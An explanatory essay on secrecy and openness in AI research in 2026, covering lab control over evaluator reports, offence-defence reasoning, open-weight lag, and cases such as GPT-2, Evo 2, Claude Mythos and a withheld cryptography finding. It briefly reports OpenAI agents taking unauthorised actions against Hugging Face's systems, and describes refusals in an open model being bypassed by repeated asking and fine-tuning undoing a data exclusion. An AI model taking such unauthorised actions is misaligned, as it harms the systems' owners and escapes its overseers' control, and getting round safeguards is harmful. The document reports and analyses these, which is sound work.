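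Deciding who can edit an evaluator's report is difficult. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September 2026 that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" a few days later. But both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two unnamed people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). The companies feared that evaluators working inside them would take their secrets to a rival. The parties discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring evaluators from working at two laboratories at once.

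*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were still asking for strict control on 5 October, but that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October. Anthropic answered that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but that firms new to the work had to let it review and approve their reports until they knew its models better. OpenAI denied seeking approval over entire reports. It said it usually removed confidential details, and that evaluators were free to tell readers about any large cuts.

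In August 2026, METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, reported on OpenAI agents that had taken unauthorised actions against Hugging Face's systems. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had access to more than a thousand logs, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026). OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. After its comments, the investigators also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone. Comments on tone can make a report fairer, but they are unrelated to protecting trade secrets. The investigators said that, apart from exclusions they had marked, they had left out no other information relevant to their conclusions.

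*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, November 2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had a right to disclose the removals, and it listed the important kinds of evidence that it could and could not discuss.

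Anthropic did not stop METR from publishing its disagreements. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as the risk report, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. METR had seen a private version of the risk report and other internal data, so it could question the company's judgement in ways an ordinary reader could not.

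Readers still have to trust someone, but trusting METR is an improvement on trusting Anthropic because METR doesn't sell the model. However, METR said that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and that it was unsure how to put them together, so more readers would help. The civil war studies described earlier looked sound until outsiders examined the code and data, and nobody outside can do the same for METR's assessment.

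Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the field can't develop safety standards while it has to rely on opaque judgement. An auditor checks a company's accounts against settled rules, but Cotra points out that AI has no settled methods for measuring whether a system might try to escape human control, and that companies rarely make standardised claims that an outsider could verify. If so, evaluators are still working out the rules, and to do that they need other researchers to see and debate the evidence.

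OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November 2026. Mowshowitz considers them credible partners doing valuable work, but says the agreements give them less than the employee-level access Altman promised in September.

### Is the secrecy justified?

Companies have a commercial reason to keep their methods secret. Suppose a company spends $100 million testing 50 changes to its training method, and two of them work. Once it publishes those two, a rival can adopt them for a few million dollars without repeating the 48 failures. Patents offer little protection. Nur Ahmed of the University of Arkansas contrasts AI with the drug industry, where a company can publish a finding and still protect it with a patent. An outsider can analyse a rival's pill, but usually can't tell from a chatbot's answers how it was trained.

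Google's experience with the Transformer has become the standard warning against publishing. Google published the design in 2017 and patented parts of it, and almost every leading language model now uses it. Competitors including OpenAI built their businesses on it, but "nobody paid Google for it", Mohamed Abdalla of the University of Alberta told 许.

The Transformer is also the best argument for publishing. If Google had kept it to itself, the field would have advanced more slowly, and Google would have missed others' improvements to it. Each company gains by reading its rivals' papers and withholding its own, which is the same prisoner's dilemma as in the survey of code sharing, but with much more money at stake. University researchers lose most when everyone stops publishing, because they can't afford to repeat the experiments.

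Secrecy also works less well against competitors than it appears to. According to Zeki's figures, 60% of the people who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI. Even if they take no documents with them, they probably remember which ideas failed. A six-month embargo may therefore delay doctoral students more than it delays rival companies.

Companies also cite security as a reason not to publish, and for some information they are clearly right. For example, no evaluator needs to publish working instructions for getting round a model's safeguards. It is less certain that secrecy slows down dangerous AI. Emma Pierson of the University of California, Berkeley, told 许 that research could speed up the development of harmful models whether companies published it or kept it secret.

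Commercial reasons seem to justify withholding a new training technique, at least for a time, but they are a poor excuse for withholding evidence about a claim the company has made in public. A company that advertises its model as the safest or the best at medicine is asking people to rely on that claim, and ought to let someone check it. But the two kinds of information overlap. Someone familiar with past negotiations told Reuters that information laboratories regard as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to judging a model's risk. For example, knowing how much computing power went into a model would help a rival plan its next one and help an evaluator judge how fast the company is moving.

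## When does sharing help misuse more than defence?

Publishing research helps misuse more than defence when attackers can apply the work but could not have produced it themselves, and defenders have no easy fix. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, suspect that this happens more often in AI than in computer security, where researchers routinely publish the flaws they find. Withholding a model's weights mostly delays misuse, and not for very long. On most measures from 2026, the best open-weight models trail the best closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service, by three to seven months.

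### What attackers and defenders gain

The term "offence-defence balance" comes from international relations, where it means how easy it is to attack compared with defending. Shevlane and Dafoe apply the term to research, and ask whether publishing a piece of knowledge does more to help people who would cause harm or people who would prevent it. They deliberately leave out the other benefits of publishing, such as economic growth and better science, so a paper could be bad for security and still worth publishing.

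They first ask whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, by working it out themselves or hearing it from one another. If so, publication adds little. They then ask whether attackers could use it. An attacker has to come across the paper, understand it, and have whatever else the attack requires. Some papers contain nearly everything an attacker needs, while others are useless without a laboratory and a large budget.

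Publication most helps people of middling ability, because beginners can't apply the work and experts don't need it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range the "Goldilocks zone", and who falls within it depends on what is released. A deep insight helps even strong teams that had not quite reached it. Code helps weaker teams, because strong teams could write their own from the paper. Model weights help people who could not afford to train the model.

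Defenders also benefit from shared knowledge only if they can apply it and would not have found it themselves. A warning helps little if the danger was already obvious, and more if it gets many people working on a fix. But some weaknesses have no good fix, and some fixes spread slowly because thousands of people each have to act.

Programmers can often write a patch for a software flaw within weeks, and many computers install it automatically. Flaws in locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from the key to a single door, and the only complete fix was to stop using master keys, one building at a time. Locksmiths called the researcher, who came from computer security, irresponsible.

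Nuclear engineering is the extreme case. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that a centrifuge blueprint doesn't help anyone design a bunker. If someone in the 1960s had published how to enrich uranium, more countries could have built bombs, but none could have defended itself better.

### Why AI may differ from computer security

When OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-2 in 2019, both the company and its critics borrowed arguments from computer security. Shevlane and Dafoe doubt that those arguments apply to AI, because its misuse often exploits ordinary social habits instead of faulty code. They give the example of criminals who used an artificial voice to impersonate a company's chief executive on the telephone. The criminals exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is useful and can't be fixed with a software patch. Warning everyone to distrust what they hear may also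 make people stop believing genuine calls.

Detectors are a common answer to worries about misuse, and defenders may be able to build them from the same published model, but attackers can practise against them. The researchers who built Grover, a system that writes fake news articles, filtered its output through a detector and found that the articles that got past were harder to catch, unless the detector could train on many of them. Detecting fake voices on the telephone would also mean monitoring people's calls and sometimes flagging real callers as fake.

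Another reply is that hostile governments can build these systems without help. Some probably can, but Shevlane and Dafoe answer that most wrongdoers have much less talent and computing power than a government. They add that the defenders are sometimes large technology companies, whose many researchers may be the people most likely to make a discovery unaided. In those cases, attackers learn more from publication than defenders do.

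They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will be bad for security "in a significant fraction of cases". They argue from examples and don't estimate the fraction, so the paper is more useful as a list of questions than as a general conclusion about the field.

The contrast with computer security has weakened since 2020, mainly because software has become harder to defend. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) reports a test in which GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users. A published fix has always shown attackers where the flaw was, but they used to need more time and skill to exploit it. By Shevlane and Dafoe's criteria, disclosure in software is now riskier than they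 assumed, at least until companies deliver fixes faster.

### What does release add to what is already available?

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, ask a narrower question about open-weight models. They define marginal risk as the risk that such a model adds to what closed models and older technology, such as web search, already make possible. An open model that recites facts about viruses from Wikipedia adds almost nothing. They propose six steps for assessing a given misuse:

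1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Describe how large the risk is without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Work out how easily defenders could respond to the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They checked seven earlier studies against this list, each on a different misuse, and only one covered every step adequately. They say the other six were not necessarily wrong, but had not shown on their own that open models made things worse.

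The results of this test can vary widely between misuses. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the same models while having better access to their own systems. They judged the marginal risk considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Users had fine-tuned open image models to depict particular people, the models ran on ordinary laptops, and any safeguards were easy to get round.

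The low rating for software assumed that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. That now looks doubtful. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that two closed models made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability the institute had seen, both in April 2026. An assessment of marginal risk can go out of date within a couple of years, but a release it justified cannot be undone.

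The choice of baseline matters even more. Suppose ten groups in turn release slightly better voice-cloning models, and each release cuts the effort needed for a convincing fraud by a fifth. After all ten, the effort is 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11, or about a ninth, of what it was. Yet each group could truthfully have said that its own release made little difference compared with the previous model.

Shevlane and Dafoe reject this kind of reasoning. They think researchers should ignore the argument that a paper adds little to the existing literature, or that somebody else will soon publish the same thing, and should ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" That question is better for setting a norm, but marginal risk is a better guide for a single group whose rivals have already released an equally good model. Asking the field-wide question in that case can lead the group to give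 up the benefits of release without reducing misuse.

### A voice-cloning system, artefact by artefact

*Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (Ovadya and Whittlestone, 2019) uses voice cloning as its main example. Suppose a university group builds a system for patients who are about to lose their speech. A patient records one minute of talking, and the system can then read any text aloud in that voice. The obvious misuse is a phone call in which a fraudster pretends to be a relative who needs money.

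| Artefact | What a fraudster gains | What a defender gains | Sensible default |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level description | Little, if fraudsters know that cloning works | A warning not to treat a voice as proof of identity | Publish |
| Results | Evidence that cloning is worth the trouble | A sense of how urgent the problem is | Publish |
| Detailed description and algorithm | Instructions for a skilled engineer | Clues for building detectors | Depends on the cost of rebuilding |
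| Code | Weeks or months of saved work | The same saving | Usually follows the detailed description |
| Training data | Material for training another model | Real speech for testing detectors | Share only as the speakers agreed |
| Weights | A working system, with no training to pay for | Unlimited samples, and a system to test for flaws | Offer a controlled service |

Even the high-level description carries some risk. Ovadya and Whittlestone call this an "attention hazard", meaning that publicity may give criminals an idea they had not considered. A respected university's results may also help a scammer persuade a boss that voice cloning works. But telephone companies may do nothing about faked caller numbers until the public is worried, so the same publicity can lead to better defences. Criminals were already using artificial voices by 2019, so keeping quiet about the idea would protect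 very few people.

The weights are different because releasing them ends the group's control over how the system is used. On its own website, the group could ask each patient to read out a random sentence, to check that the person being cloned had agreed. It could also add a watermark, a hidden signal that marks the audio as artificial. Someone with the weights could skip the check and try to remove the watermark. The best reason to publish the method but withhold the weights is that other scientists can study the idea and patients can use the system, while most fraudsters can't.

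Under this arrangement, patients have to send their private conversations through the university's computers, and they lose their voices again if the grant runs out and the service closes. A hospital that had the weights could run the system itself for as long as it liked.

Withholding the weights achieves less when the system is easy to rebuild. Suppose an engineer could rebuild it from the paper in three months for $30,000, and training it on public recordings cost another $2,000. A gang that expected to steal $500,000 would pay that. Withholding the weights would then stop pranksters and small-time crooks, who may be numerous, but would only delay the gang by three months, because the paper's detailed description has already given away most of the capability.

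Now suppose training cost $5 million and needed private recordings of 100,000 speakers. The paper alone would be nearly useless to the gang, but the weights would give it almost the whole capability. Most systems lie between these cases, and as computing costs fall, a paper alone becomes more useful. Well-funded rivals rebuilt AlphaFold 3 within months from its published description.

A short description of a method is sometimes enough to enable misuse. If the group's discovery were a simple change to a voice model that anyone can already download, a competent programmer might be able to reproduce it from one paragraph. Withholding the code and weights would then do little to prevent misuse, so the group would have to decide how much of the method itself to share.

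Researchers should also think beyond their current system. A voice cloner that takes ten seconds to produce each sentence is no use on a live call, but next year's version may be faster. Shevlane and Dafoe recommend judging the family of methods that a paper will lead to, instead of being reassured by one system's weaknesses. Ovadya and Whittlestone add that two papers that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. For example, someone could combine a voice cloner with a fluent chatbot to make thousands of fraudulent calls.

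The next step after releasing the weights is turning the working model into a tool that anyone can use. In 2019, software that changed a person's expression in live video had existed for three years, but nobody had made it into a product that was easy to use. Websites that generated realistic faces at the press of a button, however, had made fake profile pictures available to everyone. Ovadya and Whittlestone call this progression an "access ratchet", because wider access is very hard to reverse.

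The group still needs to know what fraudsters can already get. Kapoor and colleagues reviewed Ovadya and Whittlestone's analysis and found the threat and assumptions clear, but found little direct comparison with closed models or other technology. If an equally good voice model is already available to download, withholding the new one protects nobody and leaves patients worse off. It would also help to know how many of these frauds depend on a perfect voice, since a frightened grandparent may be convinced by a bad imitation over a crackling line.

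### How much time does withholding weights buy?

For general-purpose models, several groups have measured how long open-weight models take to match closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) finds the first public closed model to reach each open model's score on a combined index of tests. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, the model matched a closed model released 64 days earlier. It was still the best open-weight model on 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The lag was about twice as long for the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo.

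Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that open models lagged behind the leading models by an average of four months, measured daily from January to late May 2026. It counted an open model as having caught up once its score was not significantly worse. Requiring a strictly higher score raised the average to six months. Its earlier study, covering January 2023 to October 2025, had found a lag of three months. In Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), an advocate of openness reaches a similar figure from the length of the tasks that models can complete.

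These figures may understate how far open models lag behind closed ones. Developers can tune a model to well-known public tests, and *How far behind are open models?*, which used 17 tests in all, found a much longer lag on private ones. Closed developers also don't release some of their best models, so the public record understates their lead.

AISI found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 was about four months behind closed models on short hacking tasks and about seven months behind on long simulated attacks. For most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, thought GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. Barry measured its successor, GLM-5.3, in October in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

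| Measured by | What was compared | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General index, best open-weight model | 3 |
| Raschka | General index, best American open-weight model | 6 |
| Epoch AI | General index, average for early 2026 | 4 (6 on the stricter test) |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks completed | 4.4 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4–6 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests | 8–10 |
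| AISI | Hacking | 4–7 |
| Barry | Hacking | 6–7 |

Open models keep getting more capable even when their lag behind closed models is stable. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says the gap in hacking has "broadly held", but that Kimi now performs about as well as a closed Anthropic model from June on three new simulated networks. Kimi's weights came out about five months after that model.

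People with only a home computer have to wait longer for frontier-level models, because the largest open models don't fit on one. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year. Renting computing power is cheap, though. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2, against about $85 with comparable closed models.

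The lag depends on what companies choose to release, not only on the technology. It would grow indefinitely if every company stopped releasing weights, and it would probably shrink if closed companies published their training methods. The figures therefore show roughly how much time a leading company can gain by withholding its own weights while others keep releasing theirs.

A six-month delay before attackers get a similar model is useful if defenders have access to the closed model and can fix things quickly. Delay works best in software, where defenders can search their own code for flaws and patch many of them in that time. It works worst for the social weaknesses that first made Shevlane and Dafoe worry about AI. Voice fraud exploits one of these, and banks and families will not change how they recognise people in six months.

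### The arguments on both sides

Openness lets outsiders find flaws that the developer missed or prefers not to disclose. Kapoor and colleagues list research on privacy, security and the inner workings of models that relied on downloadable weights. Researchers can also repeat an experiment on downloaded weights years later, which they can't do with a hosted model that the company has retired.

However, people can find only some errors from the weights alone, and none of the 16 notable open releases that Mozilla looked at included the full recipe for its training data. Finding a flaw doesn't always lead to a fix either, because a criminal can keep using whichever version of a downloaded model is most useful.

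A developer can train an open-weight model to refuse harmful requests, but AISI says that people with the weights can often easily remove this safeguard. In its tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused a hacking task, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

Supporters of openness also argue that it spreads power, because people can adapt an open model to their own needs and values, while the developer of a closed model alone decides how it may be used. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that restricted releases could concentrate power in a few companies and US agencies. It adds that trying to keep models from criminals may divert money from repairing the weak systems that make attacks so damaging.

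This is a strong argument against permanent secrecy, but releasing weights spreads less power than supporters sometimes imply. Kapoor and colleagues concede that open models are unlikely to reduce concentration in the markets for chips and computing power. A small firm that downloads a huge model may still have to rent computers from one of the companies it hoped not to depend on.

Open models can help defenders directly. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents got into its systems. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, said the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, called this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Both can be right, because a technology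 company with good engineers can use a new model far more easily than a hospital with old computers. One successful defence is therefore weak evidence of how the average defender will fare.

Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argues that governments can no longer keep strong hacking tools out of the wrong hands, because freely available models have nearly caught up. That is a good reason to start strengthening defences now, but even a few months of delay is still useful because it gives defenders time to do so.

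In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026), who favours open models, revisits an earlier claim that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Claude Mythos, a closed Anthropic model with unusual hacking ability, had been released with open weights in April. Lambert had based the claim on GLM-5.3, which had since reached a similar level, with little public sign of serious harm more than a month after its release. After a run of severe software flaws came to light in October, Lambert largely stood by the claim but was nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word.

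Lambert's original argument has a gap. By the time GLM-5.3 was released, some defenders had spent months using closed models to find and patch flaws. That delay partly explains the quiet month after the release, so the month doesn't show that an open release in April would have been equally quiet. It is still evidence against the most alarming predictions, such as the podcast host Rob Wiblin's remark that Mythos would be "an actual disaster" in criminal hands.

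Whittlestone and Ovadya would expect evidence like this to change some people's minds but not others'. Someone who doubts that withholding works, because another group will release the same thing, should care a great deal whether the lag is three months or ten. Someone who expects far more dangerous systems soon may want the field to practise restraint now, even if today's models are harmless. Someone who values openness for its own sake may object to any restriction, regardless of the figures.

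Whittlestone and Ovadya's main worry about secrecy is that laboratories can use the risk of misuse as an excuse to keep valuable advances to themselves. Outsiders can rarely tell, because the information they would need to judge the danger is often being withheld too. Whittlestone and Ovadya think established procedures for deciding what to withhold would make the excuse harder to use. Without them, a company could also cite misuse to hide an embarrassing mistake.

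## What happened when work was held back for fear of misuse?

Between 2019 and 2026, AI developers made four well-known decisions to hold something back for fear of misuse. Nobody can show that any of them prevented a particular harm, because nobody saw what full release would have done. But we can see how long each restriction lasted, who got around it, and whether outsiders could judge the reason for it. The reason is hardest for outsiders to judge in the most recent case, because the developers haven't named the systems at risk.

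| Work | Held back | Made public at the time | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | The three larger models, the training code and most of the data | The paper and the smallest model | Full model after 264 days |
| Evo 2 (2025) | Nothing from readers, but the model never saw one group of viruses | Code, weights and training data | Permanent in the official version |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | General access | An account of its abilities | Safeguarded model of the same class after about two months |
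| Cryptographic weaknesses (December 2026) | The algorithms affected, the methods and the dates of discovery | That the weaknesses exist | No end date given |

### GPT-2: nine months in four steps

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. It had trained the model to predict the next word in text from about eight million web pages, and the largest version could continue almost any opening in fluent English. The paper explained the design and gave results for four model sizes. OpenAI released only the smallest model and the code to run it.

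OpenAI feared that people would use the larger models to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, or automate spam and abuse. It called the decision to withhold them an experiment, promised to discuss it publicly again in six months, and admitted that other groups could reproduce the work. It then released the larger models in steps. The sizes below are in parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network.

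| Date in 2019 | Largest model available | Released with it |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | The paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample output from all four sizes, for building detectors |
| 20 August | 774 million | A model agreement for sharing weights between organisations |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | A detector for GPT-2's text |

Many researchers thought OpenAI wanted publicity. Several journalists had tried the full model before the announcement, but most researchers could not use it. Anima Anandkumar, who then led machine learning research at Nvidia, accused the company of spreading hype and fear while obstructing reproducibility. In a post called *OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues* (2019), Zachary Lipton of Carnegie Mellon University asked what OpenAI could achieve by withholding a model built with techniques the whole field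 was using.

The charge of publicity-seeking is hard to settle, because a company that sincerely feared misuse and one that wanted headlines could have made the same announcement. Lipton's question was easier to test, and people did so within months. In June Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, said he had rebuilt the largest GPT-2 model and would release it. After talking to OpenAI staff and others, he decided not to. He still doubted that GPT-2 was dangerous, but thought researchers should get into the habit of respecting each other's safety concerns before a dangerous model appeared. His copy also proved weaker than the original.

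In August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, released their own model with 1.5 billion parameters, the same size as the full GPT-2. They had trained it with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing, and argued that plenty of other people could have done the same. The next month the software company Salesforce released a slightly larger language model. The public therefore went without a model of GPT-2's full size for about six months, rather than the nine OpenAI took to release its own.

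OpenAI's own report on the episode, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), found no strong evidence of misuse. People on some online forums had discussed using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but OpenAI saw no sign that they were building anything. When partners at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of the model's writing out of 10, the 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The last doubling in size added only 0.19 points, which made it easier to justify releasing the full model once the 774-million version was out.

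But watching forums catches only careless people. In October 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used GPT-2 to write 1,001 comments on an Idaho proposal about Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes, and submitted them to a federal website. They made up more than half of the comments the website received on the proposal. When Weiss later tested whether people could tell such comments from human ones, they did no better than guessing. The agency found out because Weiss told it and withdrew the comments. A lobbyist who did the same thing would have kept quiet, and OpenAI's report would have been the same.

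OpenAI put the detector's accuracy at about 95% and said this was too low to rely on alone. If 100 of 10,000 comments were machine-written and the detector was wrong 5% of the time on both kinds of comment, it would flag 95 machine-written comments and 495 human ones, so people would have written about five in six of the flagged comments.

### Evo 2: leaving something out of the training data

The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, and its partners tried to withhold an ability of their model Evo 2 without withholding its weights, code or training data. They released all three in February 2025, which puts Evo 2 at the fully open end of Solaiman's scale. The model learned from DNA much as GPT-2 learned from web pages, by predicting the next letter in a sequence, and it trained on about nine trillion letters from all the main branches of life.

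Evo 2's developers left out of its training data the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms with complex cells, including animals, plants and fungi). They were concerned that a model that handled those genomes well might help somebody design or alter a dangerous virus. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model performed at about chance level on tasks involving proteins from human viruses. It was useful on other tasks, such as telling harmful from harmless mutations in BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer, which it did with more than 90% accuracy.

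This approach hinders science less than withholding the model would. But it denies everyone a model that works well on viruses, including people with good reasons to want one, such as those who design vaccines and antiviral drugs.

Anyone who downloads Evo 2's weights can train it further on the viral genomes that were excluded from its training data, because those genomes are in public databases. *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black et al., 2025) found that further training partly undid the exclusion. The model got better at predicting viral sequences it had never seen. This doesn't show that Evo 2 is dangerous, since making a working virus takes a laboratory and skill as well as a predicted sequence.

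Exclusion has worked better in at least one test on text. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), EleutherAI and AISI removed material on dangerous biology from the training data of small language models. The models resisted attempts to restore the knowledge through further training on up to 300 million tokens, but they could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt. It is unclear why the two results differ. One guess is that viruses use the same genetic code as their hosts, so training on animal and plant genomes already gives a model much of what it needs, whereas general text teaches a language model little about a specialised technique.

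Black and colleagues could run their test because the Evo 2 team had said exactly what it left out and had released everything else. The safeguard was weaker than one might have hoped, and people planning the next genome model now know that. A company that quietly filtered its data and offered the model only as a service would have been safer from this attack, but other researchers would have learned nothing from it.

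### Claude Mythos Preview: selected users first

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said was too good at hacking to offer to everyone. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*, the company showed at the launch that the model could find and exploit software flaws on its own in a very wide range of programs. Anthropic gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had anything similar. The first partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation.

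Anthropic published a long account of the model's abilities, but outsiders couldn't try the model themselves. Some suspected hype, since calling a model too dangerous to sell also promotes the company that made it. The security firm AISLE reported that small open-weight models could spot some of the flaws Anthropic's model had found when AISLE showed them the relevant piece of code. Finding that piece in a large program is much harder, so AISLE's test weakens Anthropic's case but doesn't refute it.

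Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June, in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but thought the practical gain in finding them was unclear. Attackers and defenders both need to find flaws. Turning a flaw into a working attack is mostly the attacker's job, though it also helps defenders decide which flaws to fix first. If Epoch AI is right, the case for withholding the model from the public was stronger than the case for expecting Project Glasswing to repair a great deal of software.

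On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Most people got the general ability, but Anthropic still withheld the most dangerous part of it through a filter. Anthropic could keep this restriction because it had never released the weights. OpenAI could not restrict GPT-2 this way once people had downloaded it.

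Other companies have since introduced similar restrictions. On 1 September OpenAI said it would soon release its Astra model broadly. It had judged that the model crossed its "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that it planned to limit the strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first. By the autumn, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had roughly matched Mythos Preview, which gave the selected organisations a head start of around half a year. The best measure of whether the restriction was worthwhile would be how much they repaired in that time, but no public count covers all the organisations.

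### The December 2026 cryptography announcement

Anthropic's models had already found weaknesses in cryptography twice that year, and both times the company published the details. In July it described two attacks that Mythos Preview had helped discover. One significantly weakened HAWK, a new digital signature scheme, and the other worked on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Anthropic said neither attack affected any system in use.

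On 30 November it published papers on lattices, the many-dimensional grids behind some "post-quantum" encryption, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers. The papers describe a way to attack this encryption with a quantum computer. Steven Bellovin of Columbia University, in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), joked that the computer would have to be noticeably larger than the universe. According to Knodel's *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (2026), outside cryptographers examined the work before publication and found no practical break.

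Unlike the others, the third finding concerned cryptography that people rely on now. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which sets encryption rules for America's classified systems, told operators of those systems to speed up the move to post-quantum encryption, citing discoveries that AI companies had disclosed privately. Three days later Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that each had found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. They said the new post-quantum standards do not share these weaknesses and the public faces no immediate threat.

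The companies withheld nearly everything else. They did not name the algorithms, and they said they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They had consulted the US government about what to disclose and when. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They did not directly explain why they withheld the details, but said they test their models' cryptographic abilities partly because finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. Both companies had planned to switch their own systems several years from now, but moved the date up to the first half of 2027.

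### What outsiders worked out anyway

Cryptographers took less than a day to reach a likely answer about the algorithms. The NSA's advisory listed the kinds of encryption that operators should look for in their systems. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, published *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* the same day (Valsorda, 2026). He noticed that the list covered the most common elliptic curves (equations that many websites use to set up a secure connection) but left out longer curves and RSA, an older method. He concluded that the common 256-bit curves were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought".

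Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, drew a less confident conclusion from the same list. The NSA's earlier guidance had already preferred the longer curves and large RSA keys, so the new advisory might have looked the same without any new attack. The security writer Bruce Schneier first drew the same inference as Valsorda, then added that a reliable source had told him one of the common curves was broken. Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, notes that cryptographers call an algorithm broken if it is weaker than expected, even if nobody can yet use the weakness against a real system.

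While OpenAI and Anthropic kept cryptography research unpublished, other people guessed that it was more dangerous than the companies said. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) describes fears that banks and large parts of the internet were days or weeks from becoming vulnerable. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, had received a briefing and told people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected (Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). The price of Bitcoin, which depends on an elliptic curve, fell below $50,000 on 4 December for the first time since August 2024 (Torpey, 2026, *Here Are the Best Guesses About the Undisclosed Encryption Flaws*). An American official said that people did not have to hoard food (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026, *The world is not ending*).

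The reaction to the lattice papers suggests that fuller disclosure would have calmed people down. Rumours about the papers had been just as alarming, but after Anthropic published them, outside cryptographers explained that the attack was impractical, which gave people a reason to stay calm. No outside expert can give such a reason for the withheld weaknesses. British officials have confirmed that the discovery exists and said there is no immediate threat, which is better than having only the companies' word, but they have given the public nothing to check. However, the lattice attack was impractical, and publishing the details of a practical one might have justified the panic.

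### Cryptographers disagree about the silence

The dispute is over how much the companies should withhold beyond the attack itself, which hardly anyone has argued they should publish. Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, supports careful disclosure when defenders need time. Her article *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) distinguishes this from slowing the research, which she opposes because other countries and laboratories will make the same discoveries. The article discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

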